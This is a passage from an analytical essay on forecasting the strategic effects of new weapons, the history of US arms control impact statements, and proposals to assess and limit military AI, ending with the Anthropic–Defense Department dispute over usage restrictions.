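Being first also hurt Britain, which built its early carriers before anyone understood what sustained flying from a ship required and could not afford to replace them. As van Tol puts it, the navy was learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which the inventor commits to a design when it knows least and a later entrant benefits from its mistakes.

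The US Navy kept its aviators, and from 1925 a law required the captains of its carriers to be fliers, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. The Navy could also test ideas cheaply in wargames at the Naval War College. These suggested that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could have in the air at once. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the experimental carrier *Langley* and worked out how to launch and land more aircraft.

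Even so, the Americans took until 1944 to develop the carrier fully as an independent striking force. In the 1920s, aircraft could not carry bombs that would sink a large warship, and a torpedo attack was close to suicidal. A British gunnery officer who preferred battleships in 1925 therefore had a reasonable case, but his navy lacked a way to notice when that case no longer held. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes the carrier as the dominant naval weapon by the end of the Second World War.

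The British misjudged the weapon's military use, which comes before its strategic effects in Altmann's method. The order matters because a ministry that misjudges what a weapon is for will also misjudge whom it threatens.

### Missile defence

Before Garwin and Bethe published their warning in 1968, scientific advisers had successfully opposed two American systems. The next system, Sentinel, also met opposition from people who lived near its planned bases. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) describes how a campaigner wrote to local newspapers and city officials to find out where the bases would go. At least seven of the first ten announced locations had proposed sites very close to population centres, and a congressman from Seattle put the findings in the Congressional Record.

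Many of these residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, regardless of how the system would affect Soviet planning. In March 1969, Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system that mainly protected missile silos, far from the big cities. The scientists' strategic argument against Sentinel probably benefited a great deal from residents who opposed it for other reasons.

The 1972 treaty allowed each country two small defensive sites, later reduced to one. This made Garwin and Bethe's warning hard to test, because neither side built the large defences they had worried about. Both arsenals still grew as the two countries fitted missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), so the treaty removed one motive for an arms race but left others.

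Technical studies had a second success in the 1980s, against President Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space. The American Physical Society found the technology far from ready and warned that space weapons would also threaten satellites. Altmann gives some of the credit for the government's later change of direction to two reports by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress closed it in 1995.

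The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A simple version of the 1968 warning, that missile defences lead a rival to build more missiles, does not fit what followed, because American and Russian deployed strategic warheads kept falling until about 2018. But the United States had built only a few dozen long-range interceptors, intended for a small attack, so Russia had little need for more missiles. Russia did develop new kinds of missiles. Bugos (2023) reports in *Arms Control Tomorrow* that in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented hypersonic weapons that he called invulnerable to missile defences.

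In 2025 the United States announced a plan to defend the whole country against missiles. Altmann considers full protection no more credible than it was 40 or 60 years ago. The plan would be a better test of Garwin and Bethe's prediction, which will look right again if the United States builds the system and Russia and China add missiles, though China's arsenal is already growing, partly for other reasons.

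### Blinding lasers

Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned against blinding lasers from the 1980s. They acted late by Collingridge's standard. By 1995, the United States was developing a laser that could blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, states agreed to ban the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. No army has since used such weapons widely.

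The ban is the clearest success among the six, and probably the easiest to achieve. It left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, even if these uses sometimes blinded someone by accident. Officers had little to lose from giving up a weapon that might also blind their own troops. Most armies might never have bought many blinding lasers anyway, so the absence of blinded soldiers does not prove that the ban prevented such injuries. The ban is also weak evidence about whether states would give up a weapon that could protect or threaten a nuclear arsenal, because blinding lasers had only minor military value.

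### Armed drones

After the United States began firing missiles from drones in 2001, critics predicted that the weapons would spread and that leaders would use force more readily. The first prediction has come true. The United States tried to slow the spread by selling armed drones only to a few close allies, but this had limited effect because China and Turkey sold theirs more freely.

In 2001, an armed drone was a large aircraft flown by a pilot in a distant control room. Many of the drones that later changed the war in Ukraine were small, cheap and built from commercial parts. Bugos defines drones broadly, to include uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles. A forecast that "drones will spread" can hardly be wrong under that definition, and it would not have helped a ministry in 2001 decide which drones to prepare for.

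Lin-Greenberg's evidence suggests that critics were only half right about drones and the use of force, because the more frequent incidents also tend to be milder. The critics had thought carefully about how drones would tempt their owners to use force, but less about how the other side would feel about shooting down an uncrewed aircraft.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. By 1975 six or seven countries had them, depending on whether one counts India, which tested a device in 1974 but called the test peaceful.

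Kennedy said nuclear weapons would spread unless efforts to prevent it succeeded, so the low number of nuclear-armed countries does not by itself show that he was wrong. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States offered its allies protection and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons programmes. Kennedy's warning probably helped build support for these efforts.

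It probably also overstated the danger. Such forecasts tend to count the countries that could build a bomb, but many of those countries did not want one. Canada had worked on the wartime project and had uranium and skilled scientists, but it never started its own weapons programme. An assessor of military AI would make the same mistake by assuming that every country able to copy the software will deploy it.

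The carrier also prompted a false alarm. Hone and colleagues write that after 1945, nuclear weapons seemed for a time to have made carriers useless, because only large aircraft could lift the first bombs. That limit proved temporary, as bombs became lighter and better catapults and landing decks let carriers operate heavier aircraft.

Hypersonic missiles may be another case. Russia first used them in Ukraine in March 2022, and two months later the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, said he saw no "game-changing effects", according to Bugos. But a few conventional strikes are a poor test of the main fear, that such missiles would leave a nuclear-armed government too little time to think.

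### Why foresight failed, and what would help

People sometimes fail to imagine a new weapon's effects. Franck's group did not foresee missile submarines, and few critics of drones expected governments to tolerate losing them. Wargames and trials can help, especially with participants from outside the programme, because they produce reactions that nobody planned for. Some effects will still escape notice, which is why Collingridge wanted technologies that are easy to correct.

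In other cases, someone points out an effect and the people in charge dismiss it. The CIA had the calcium reports, and the Soviet leadership had Helmut Schmidt's warning about the SS-20. More imagination would not have helped either. A useful rule would require a named official to answer each serious warning in writing and state what evidence would change the answer. The CIA's analysts would then have had to explain why the Soviet Union wanted so much calcium. Steury suggests that many of them were scientists unused to information from spies, so a second team with different training might also have caught the mistake.

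A government may also expect an effect and accept it to gain an advantage, as the Nixon administration did with MIRVs. Better forecasts are of little use in such cases. The remedy has to change what the government gains or loses, for example by having a rival agree to the same limit or a legislature refuse to fund the weapon.

It can be hard to tell whether a warning never reached decision-makers or reached them and was outweighed. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, recalled "a kind of soundproof wall" between the scientists and Washington. If Stimson never saw the report, the scientists needed better access to him. But better access would have changed nothing if he knew the argument and still thought that ending the war quickly was worth the risk.

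British officers imagined the aircraft carrier's main use and planned for it in detail, but the navy then lost the people who believed in it. The case is therefore not clearly a success, an omission or a false alarm. Someone with influence over the programme had to keep testing the original assessment as aircraft improved, and a written record alone would not have been enough.

### Hindsight and selection

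Accurate warnings are easy to find in hindsight. Forecasts made between 1945 and 1949 of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb varied widely. Franck's group estimated three or four years, British intelligence expected a bomb by January 1951, and the CIA thought mid-1953 most likely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one, according to War on the Rocks.

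With so many different forecasts, at least one was likely to be close. If 20 forecasters each have a one in ten chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But an official cannot tell in advance which one that will be. Seniority would have been a poor guide in 1945, since Groves was wrong even though he knew as well as anyone how much industry a bomb required.

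Hindsight also makes the neglected evidence look more obvious than it was, because the reports that mattered were a small part of what the responsible office had to read. Steury finds it incredible in retrospect that the CIA paid so little attention to the calcium reports. But he also notes that the office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them on atomic energy, partly because crises in Berlin and elsewhere seemed more urgent.

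Famous failures are also more likely to be in the sample. People remember Pearl Harbor, but a warning that prevents something leaves no event to remember, and a mistaken warning about an unimportant weapon is usually forgotten too. The six cases here were deliberately chosen to include successes and false alarms, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample and five of the six warnings had been right, the true rate could be from about 36 percent to almost 100 percent.

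A better estimate would come from following every forecast in a set recorded in advance, including the dull ones. Researchers could check the Hamburg experts' scores for 12 technologies this way in 2030 and 2040, at least for the predictions about maturity.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Most of the cases above concern a particular weapon, but Chyba classifies AI as an enabling technology. Garwin and Bethe could analyse an interceptor and its target, whereas "military AI" includes the submarine tracker, software that summarises intelligence and drone guidance, and these may have opposite effects on stability. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to a specific AI system than to AI in general.

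Missile defence has also changed slowly enough for an argument from 1968 to remain useful in 2026, whereas an assessment of what an AI model can do may be out of date within months. However, engineers can change software much more cheaply than the British navy could replace a carrier, so a mistake discovered late need not last 20 years.

The treaties are harder to copy for AI. In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) notes that governments cannot count or monitor AI as easily as missiles. He attributes the lack of limits partly to this and partly to a failure to understand how new technologies could lead to nuclear war. Commercial demand is another obstacle, because AI that can help a military often comes from companies with millions of other customers, whereas hardly any civilian business depended on blinding lasers.

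Franck's argument about secrecy applies more directly to AI. Researchers in many countries know the basic methods of AI, just as physicists in 1945 knew the basic facts of nuclear power. Steury writes that one of the Soviet Union's greatest advantages after Hiroshima was knowing for certain that a bomb could work. When a company releases an AI system for sale, its competitors immediately learn that such a system can work.

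## Requiring assessments by law: the US arms control impact statements

The Nixon administration did not have to give Congress a written account of what MIRVs would do to the arms race, because no law required one. Congress created such a duty in November 1975. It amended the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Gerard Smith had run during SALT, so that some requests for military funding had to include "a complete statement analyzing the impact" on arms control policy and negotiations. These arms control impact statements had to accompany requests for:

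- every programme for nuclear weapons, or for facilities and vehicles mainly intended to deliver them, whatever its cost
- other programmes for weapons, ammunition or military facilities that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year
- any other programme involving "weapons systems or technology" that the National Security Council, advised by the agency's director, judged to have a significant impact.

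The agency took arms control to mean making war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. A complete statement would therefore have covered much of what Altmann's stability criteria cover. Congress modeled the statements on the environmental impact statement, which federal agencies had been writing since 1970 for major projects that affect the environment.

### Objections inside the Ford administration

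The original House bill was stricter than the final law. It would have required a weapon's sponsor to send the arms control agency a detailed statement, including alternatives, at least 30 days before asking Congress to authorise the programme. The agency's director would have written a separate appraisal, and Congress would have received both.

Hoffmann (1975), the Pentagon's general counsel, objected in a letter to the House Armed Services Committee that private citizens could use the statements to challenge defence policy in court, as they did under environmental laws. He also feared that a weapon would need a new statement at every stage from research to deployment. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted a compromise, and in May the deputy secretary of state told Congress that the administration would accept one. Kissinger then sided with the Pentagon against impact statements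 in any form.

Congress passed a weaker version anyway. It dropped the 30-day rule, and the agency's director would advise a committee only if the committee asked. A new clause barred courts from enforcing the requirement or judging whether a statement was adequate.

In November 1975, President Ford's advisers still disagreed about whether he should sign the bill (Cannon, 1975, *Enrolled Bill S. 1517*). The Pentagon thought the law would give the arms control agency and its allies in Congress a "blocking power" over weapons. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which developed nuclear warheads, warned that the statements would spread treaty positions, intelligence estimates and weapon designs. It estimated that it would have to prepare between five and 55 statements in the first year, at a cost of $200,000 to $2 million.

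The National Security Council staff argued that because American policy was to stay ahead of Soviet technology, a statement on almost any new weapon would have to conclude that it might provoke a Soviet effort to catch up. Opponents of the weapon, they said, would then quote the statement. Critics of MIRVs had made much the same forecast in 1969, and the staff now used it as a reason not to write such forecasts down. Their stronger objection was that the statements would leave out a weapon's security benefits.

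Justice Department lawyers thought the constitutional objections were exaggerated, since the bill only required reports and the president would keep the final decision. The State Department disliked the requirement but expected Congress to override a veto, because the House had passed its version by 382 votes to 28 and the Senate by 76 to 8. The department advised Ford to sign the bill and interpret it "as narrowly as possible". He signed it on 29 November.

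### What Congress received

Elmer Staats, head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the first two sets of statements in *Statements That Analyze Effects of Proposed Programs on Arms Control Need Improvement* (Staats, 1977). He found that most of the first set were no longer than a paragraph and dealt overwhelmingly with the programmes' good points. The first set also arrived after Congress had authorised the year's defence budget.

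| Sent to Congress | What the government covered |
|---|---|
| August 1976 | 16 statements, from an estimated 70 programmes that may have needed one |
| January 1977 | 26 statements, plus a list of 76 programmes said to have no impact |
| March 1978 | About half of 300 budget items that met the criteria |

The share of programmes with a statement hardly changed, from 23 percent to 25 percent, although the second set looks like an improvement. The third row counts budget items instead of programmes, so it cannot show whether coverage improved after that.

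The Congressional Research Service thought roughly half of the 76 programmes on the list needed statements. The list included attack submarines, an aircraft for hunting submarines and research on better re-entry systems for ballistic missiles. It also included some precursors of military AI: drones, a computer for directing artillery, and an automated air-defence system that detected targets, evaluated threats and assigned weapons to them.

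Staats reprints the public version of one statement, on a nuclear-armed cruise missile launched from bombers. Officials wrote that the missile was consistent with every American arms control obligation and would help deterrence. They conceded that limits on its range would be hard to verify and argued, reasonably, that bombers take too long to arrive for the missile to be much use in a first strike. But they did not ask how the Soviet Union might respond.

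GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) lists several reasons for the gaps in the third set. The arms control agency considered some items insignificant and overlooked others. It had not received the Energy Department's complete budget and had worked from the previous year's budget documents.

### Why the statements were weak

The programmes' own sponsors drafted the first set of statements. One defence official complained to Staats's auditors that Congress had "asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot". A National Security Council official drafted most of the second set from the arms control agency's internal analyses, but the statements improved little. The auditors compared ten of those analyses with the final statements and found that the analyses were longer, but only a few contained criticisms missing from the statements.

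This counts against the idea that an independent author would solve the problem, though the agency was not very independent. It needed Pentagon information for treaty negotiations and did not want to lose it in a quarrel over impact statements. Defence officials who had answered questions by telephone began to insist on meetings, and sometimes let the agency's analysts read documents but not take notes. The law entitled the director to "full and timely access", but the agency was reluctant to appeal when officials refused. Staats also notes that the agency might have written differently for Congress than for its own director.

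The law left its main terms undefined. The Pentagon argued that a short statement could be "complete" and that "negotiations" meant only formal talks already under way. Under that reading, MIRVs would not have counted as affecting negotiations in 1968, because SALT began a year later. The agency's director testified that his staff had spent 6,400 hours on the second set of statements, much of it defending their reading of the law. That averages about 250 hours per statement, each a few paragraphs long.

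The agency also wanted statements on civilian projects such as the breeder reactor, which produces plutonium, but the Energy Department objected. In February 1978 a Justice Department opinion, *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. § 2576)*, sided with the Energy Department because it read "weapons" in the phrase "weapons systems or technology" as modifying both "systems" and "technology".

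A programme's cost was a poor measure of its danger. The thresholds covered routine purchases of ammunition but could miss cheap chemical or biological weapons. An agency could also divide a programme into parts that each fell below the threshold, though Staats found no sign that anyone had done so deliberately. Congress had intended the third category to cover cheap programmes with large effects, but no statements were written under it in the first two years.

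Officials also judged programmes one at a time. They listed the Minuteman missile's improved guidance, its new re-entry vehicle and that vehicle's warhead as separate items, although a Soviet planner would have worried about the three together.

Classification kept some of the analysis from outside experts, who might have noticed such omissions, and the 1975 law did not require a public version. Nobody could sue over a missing or empty statement. Congress could have withheld the money, but in 1976 it authorised the defence budget without waiting for the statements.

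Congress fixed some of these problems in August 1978. *Public Law 95-338* (1978) prohibited the government from sending Congress a funding request without its impact statement, allowed one statement to cover a group of related programmes and required an unclassified version of any secret statement. It also replaced the disputed phrase with "technology with potential military application or weapons systems", which undid the Justice Department's interpretation within six months. The law did not define "complete", name an independent author or give the courts a role.

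### Later statements and the repeal

The statements became more substantial over time. Those of 1976 were single paragraphs, which would have given campaigners little to reprint. In March 1979 the Federation of American Scientists published excerpts alongside *Both Hawks and Doves Should Insist on Reductions of MIRVed ICBMs*, an editorial against the planned MX missile, and told readers that they offered "revealing insights" into the momentum of the arms race. By fiscal year 1982, the chapter on land-based missiles ran to about 45 pages.

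It is harder to find a decision that the statements changed. The Carter administration had moved the MX into full-scale development a month before the editorial appeared, without knowing how it would base the missile. The federation attributed the decision to pressure on the administration to win hawkish senators' votes for the next SALT treaty.

Congress later used its control over funding more directly, by restricting the MX missile's funds for fiscal 1985. To have the restrictions lifted, the White House submitted *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile*, which concluded that the missile was consistent with arms control policy and improved the prospects for stability. Congress received an assessment of a particular weapon, but it came from the administration that wanted to buy the missile.

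The government was still sending impact statements to Congress in March 1992, according to the Congressional Record's index entry, *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. Koplow (2022), in *Un-Repeal*, calls the process a "conspicuous failure" that hardly ever changed an outcome. A requirement can have unrecorded effects, for example if officials drop a bad idea to avoid defending it in writing. But State Department officials told Staats that the early statements raised no issues that the government had not already discussed.

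Congress abolished the statements in April 1994. Part of the law remains in the U.S. Code section now called *Arms control information*. Agencies planning such programmes must still provide details of them, and since 1999 these have gone to the secretary of state. The section no longer requires anyone to analyse the effects or report them to Congress.

### Why environmental statements survived

Koplow compares this record with that of environmental impact statements, which spread to other levels of American government and to other countries. The agency responsible for a project usually prepares its environmental statement too, so who writes the statements does not explain the difference.

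The courts probably explain more of it. Under the environmental law, opponents could sue over whether a project's effects were significant enough to require a full statement. According to Marten Law's *Debt Ceiling Agreement Aims to Speed, Simplify NEPA Review*, judges hinted that any one of ten listed factors might be enough to require one. An agency could avoid the full statement by making a shorter assessment and formally finding no significant impact, but a court could review that finding. The 76 weapons programmes of 1977 were covered in only a sentence or two each.

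Environmental agencies also had common procedures. *New Rules for the NEPA Process* describes one, "scoping", in which the participants decide at the start which issues a statement will examine in depth. The agencies that wrote arms control statements agreed on only three broad criteria: a programme's effect on negotiations, its consistency with government policy and its compliance with existing agreements. The arms control agency drew up more detailed questions, including whether a weapon would make a crisis less stable, but never formally adopted them.

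The comparison makes environmental law look slightly more effective than it is. That law also requires statements for proposed legislation, which are the closest equivalent to statements attached to a budget request. Into the 1990s, agencies usually prepared these only after someone had sued, if they prepared them at all. Statements addressed to a legislature may be weak whatever their subject, unless its members insist on them. People who live near a proposed dam also have a strong reason to read and challenge its environmental statement, whereas many of the people a new missile would endanger live in the rival country.

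### Koplow's proposal and the objections to it

Koplow wants to revive the arms control impact statements, modified to draw on what worked elsewhere. He hopes to encourage more systematic analysis of major weapons, give Congress and the public better and earlier information, and establish arms control as part of sound security policy.

The most influential objection in Washington today would be delay, because officials there treat slow purchasing as a danger in itself. Environmental reviews became so slow that Congress simplified them. The arms control statements took little work by comparison, since even 250 hours is about six weeks of one person's time. A serious assessment would take much longer, but analysts could do most of it while engineers were still developing the weapon.

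Deciding how much to publish is a harder problem. If an official assessment found that the submarine tracker could locate all of a rival's missile boats, publishing it would confirm the rival's worst fear. If it found that the tracker could not, the rival might not believe it. A public version could describe the system's functions and the questions the assessors considered, but leave out performance figures. That would protect the tracker's secrets but make the conclusions much harder for outside experts to check.

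The record best supports the third objection, that the statements would be paperwork that changes nothing. Writing better statements would not be enough to answer this objection, since the longer ones of the late 1970s and early 1980s apparently had little more effect than the short ones. For an assessment to change anything, someone with power over the programme has to respond to its findings.

### A trigger for military AI

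Suppose a $3 million software update raises a submarine tracker's detection rate from 20 to 90 percent, enough to put a rival's second-strike capability in doubt. The update is not a nuclear weapon and costs far less than $50 million, so by itself it would have needed a statement under the 1975 law only if the National Security Council had asked for one. Lowering the threshold to $3 million would cover the update, but also a huge number of purchases of trucks and spare parts.

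A trigger could instead depend on what a system does. The following draft is an illustration, not an existing proposal, and its numbers are only examples.

1. **Function.** A programme or software change needs an assessment, whatever its cost, if it would help to find or attack another state's nuclear forces or their warning and command systems, if it would let a weapon select and attack another state's forces without further human intervention, or if it would advise people who are deciding whether to begin using force against another state.
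2. **Screening.** The defence ministry notifies an outside office of every programme that might qualify. The office decides within 15 days and records its reasons.
3. **Author.** The same office writes the assessment, with security clearances and direct access to test data. The sponsor may attach a reply but may not edit the text.
4. **Scope.** The assessment covers related systems together, each main rival's likely first response, and possible future treaties as well as current ones.
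5. **Deadline.** The legislature receives the assessment at least 60 days before it votes on money for the next stage. If the office is late even though the sponsor supplied its data on time, the vote may go ahead.
6. **Answer.** Before the vote, the defence minister replies in writing to each adverse finding, either by changing the programme or by explaining why not and what evidence would change that view.
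7. **Publication.** Legislators with clearance see everything, and the public sees a version without sensitive details.

The table applies the 1975 law and the draft to four cases.

| Case | 1975 law | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million a year of rifle ammunition | Statement required | No assessment |
| $3 million update to the submarine tracker | Only if the National Security Council asked | Assessment required |
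| Software that warns soldiers in battle about non-combatants | Only above the cost threshold, or if the council asked | No assessment |
| General-purpose chatbot that an analyst uses to write an intelligence briefing | Only if the council asked | Depends on the uses that the ministry has declared |

The last case shows a weakness in the draft. A chatbot, not a targeting system, wrongly reported nuclear components on a Chinese cargo ship, and a ministry could buy such software for office work without mentioning intelligence. The screening office would need to know how people use a product as well as the purpose stated in the contract.

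The office would also need to be independent in a way that the arms control agency was not. Clinton (1995), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report*, endorsed the agency's original purpose of giving the president "unfiltered arms control analysis". The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* argued against this kind of reasoning that arms control is only one means of protecting a country and should not have an agency to advocate it. That is a fair warning about how to choose the staff. An office that only assesses weapons would have less reason to exaggerate a danger or keep quiet about one than an office that also negotiates treaties, which has a stake in the findings and needs the ministry's goodwill.

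Congress already commissions some outside work of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Mandates Studies on Nuclear War* (2021) reports that Congress gave the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine 18 months to assess the environmental effects of nuclear war. That assignment was much easier because no particular weapon's funding depended on the study. Staats suggested paying for early analysis by setting aside a fixed share of large research projects' budgets. He expected that it would be hard to find people who understood both the technology and the negotiations but had no stake in the project.

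The staff need not be large. If the office screened 200 programmes a year at ten hours each and wrote 15 full assessments at 1,500 hours each, it would need 24,500 hours, or about 14 full-time people. In 1975 the arms control agency expected to need five additional staff. Screening keeps the number down, because full assessments of all 200 programmes would take about 170 people.

Enforcement is less certain. A court could check that the office had delivered its assessment and that the minister had answered it, without ruling on whether a weapon was stabilising. But few people would have standing to sue, and judges tend to defer to governments on defence. The legislature could instead adopt a rule that lets any member block a vote on funding while the assessment or the answer is missing. A majority could still waive the rule, much as Congress went ahead with the defence budget in 1976 before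 the first statements arrived.

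## Limiting a system and reviewing it after fielding

A minister responding to an unfavourable assessment can redesign the system, restrict where or how forces use it, delay it, decline to build it, or offer the rival a mutual limit. The table applies these choices to the submarine tracker, after an assessment found that a rival with four missile boats would fear losing them all.

| Response | What the navy keeps | What it costs | What the rival can check |
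|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign: a few short-range sensors around the navy's own ships and ports | Protection against nearby attack submarines | Warning of submarines farther out | The number and position of large sensors, but not the software |
| Restrict: no trailing of missile boats, no sensors in agreed waters | The full system everywhere else | Knowledge of where the boats are if war starts | Ship movements, though trailing could resume within days |
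| Delay: no sensor network until trials and talks finish | The option to build | Time without the system, and engineers who leave | That no network appears, but not whether the algorithm improves |
| Decline to build | Money and crews for other tasks | The defensive uses, and knowledge of what a tracker can do | The absence of visible trials and sensors, but not of secret work |
| Mutual limit | Whatever both sides agree to allow | Negotiating time and some secrecy | Whatever the agreement makes visible |

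Limits on hardware avoid the need to inspect software. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) suggests that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all armed small drones, whether autonomous or not. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, including those with conventional warheads. However, such broad limits also require states to give up versions that worried nobody.

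A rule against trailing missile boats would probably hold better in peacetime than in war. Scharre and Lamberth find that states failed to keep early twentieth-century rules that allowed submarines and bombers in some circumstances but not others. The rule could still make a crisis less dangerous before fighting starts, but it would offer little protection in a long conventional war.

A delay has to cover the step that is hardest to undo. That step was flight testing for multiple-warhead missiles, and it is probably laying the sensor network for the tracker. Work on the algorithm could continue during the delay.

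### Does restraint give the rival an advantage?

A country that limits a weapon on its own can fall behind its rivals. Japan almost stopped making guns after 1607 and barely developed its cannon. When an American squadron arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old and fired six- to eight-pound shot, while the American guns fired 64-pound shot. No rival had agreed to similar limits, and Japan had not kept up with what others were building.

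Whether the objection holds depends on how much restraint lowers the chance that the rival builds a tracker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the navy scores the outcomes +3 if only it has a tracker, 0 if neither side does, −2 if both do and −5 if only the rival does. If the navy fields its tracker, there is a 90 percent chance that the rival will follow, so the expected score is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.5. If the navy holds back, the expected score is −5 times the chance that the rival builds anyway. Restraint is therefore better only if it cuts that chance from 90 percent to below 30 percent.

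That is a large effect to expect from setting a good example. But if the navy continues its research and could field a tracker soon after the rival did, the loss from being behind halves to −2.5, and restraint is better if the chance falls below 60 percent. Waiting is much less risky for a government that keeps watching its rival and can catch up quickly.

The objection also depends on the system working. A military that declines to field an unreliable weapon may lose nothing, and a rival that fields one may harm itself. Safeguards may still put a military at a disadvantage against adversaries without them, as War on the Rocks (2026) acknowledges. Waiting ten minutes for a second source to confirm a submarine contact does little harm in peacetime, but no ship could wait that long to shoot down an incoming missile.

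Software makes restraint cheaper because a government can reverse its decision quickly, but a government that wants restraint in return usually needs an agreement.

### Conditions for a mutual limit

Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to recent treaties. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes both the injuries and the instability it causes. A workable limit needs a clear line, rules that forces can follow in practice and a way to check compliance. Having few participants also helps.

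A weapon's military value matters most to whether a ban succeeds, and many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. Chemical weapons are a partial exception. They slow an enemy by forcing troops to fight in protective gear, yet most states have refrained from using them, partly for fear of retaliation in kind. Germany and Syria did use gas, but against victims who could not retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth infer that reciprocity restrains states more than the law does, and they find that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on its success.

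The table applies their conditions to four possible limits on military AI.

| Possible limit | Value given up | Clear line? | Can a rival check? | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on any nuclear launch | Low for states with secure forces | Fairly clear | Hardly | Nine |
| No uncrewed vessels trailing missile submarines | High for a navy that plans to hunt them | Clear, if the parties define trailing | Partly, when the submarine detects its pursuer | A few navies |
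| No armed small drones | Very high after Ukraine | Clear, with a size limit | Partly, because the drones are easy to hide | Nearly all |
| No software that classifies missile submarines | Moderate | Unclear, since similar software finds other submarines | No | A few navies |

None of the options does well in every column. Scharre and Lamberth compare banning all military AI to banning industrialisation in the late nineteenth century, but they think limits on particular uses are possible.

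Checking compliance with limits on AI is harder than it was for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz do not consider their methods conclusive enough for a treaty.

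Scharre and Lamberth examine four ways around this problem:

- Inspectors could examine the software, but a state could install a different version after they left. Continuous monitoring might eventually solve this.
- States could limit visible features such as size, range and payload.
- They could regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how an uncrewed ship approaches another vessel.
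- They could restrict the specialised chips or large computing centres that some systems need. This works only while few countries can make the chips and the banned capability depends on them.

Chip controls would do little to limit the submarine tracker if its finished software ran on ordinary military computers, so limits on its sensors and ships remain the better option.

Limits also tend to build on earlier ones, so even a modest agreement can have some value. But this also makes now a poor time to start, because New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

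### Human control of nuclear weapons, and incidents at sea

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites this as an area where the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war.

Neither government gave up much by making the promise, since neither seemed eager to let a machine launch its missiles. The promise is also almost impossible to check, because an adversary cannot see what part AI plays in nuclear command. That matters somewhat less because a state needs less verification of a promise that its rival has little reason to break. Such promises are easiest to obtain where the danger is lowest. Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be less willing to sign, because automatic retaliation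 appeals most to a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war.

An agreement about the launch decision may also leave out the information behind it. The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. If both countries adopted that wording, it would cover the warnings and briefings that leaders rely on. But a weak human check would satisfy it, so the two sides would need to discuss what the human has to verify.

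Horowitz also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notifications and information sharing to prevent misunderstandings between warships, and Horowitz thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under the new agreement, states would tell each other about autonomous systems they had deployed and report accidents before the other side drew its own conclusions. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels and how armed systems signal that they are about to escalate.

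Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would retaliate. German bombers then hit central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated. A hotline might not have helped two countries already at war, but the case shows how an error can end mutual restraint. When software causes such an error, its owner may find it harder to prove that the attack was an accident.

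A state could abuse the agreement by calling a deliberate probe a malfunction. Explaining a real malfunction might also reveal a weakness or help a rival make a system more reliable. The parties could therefore start by sharing the least revealing information: where a system is operating, how to contact its owner and which signals it recognises. Each encounter at sea would then give each side some evidence of whether the other was following the rules.

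### Can a supplier set the limit?

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department tested whether a company can restrict military use of its product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out many undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

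On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but objected to any supplier holding a veto. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. He formalised it on 3 March under two laws.

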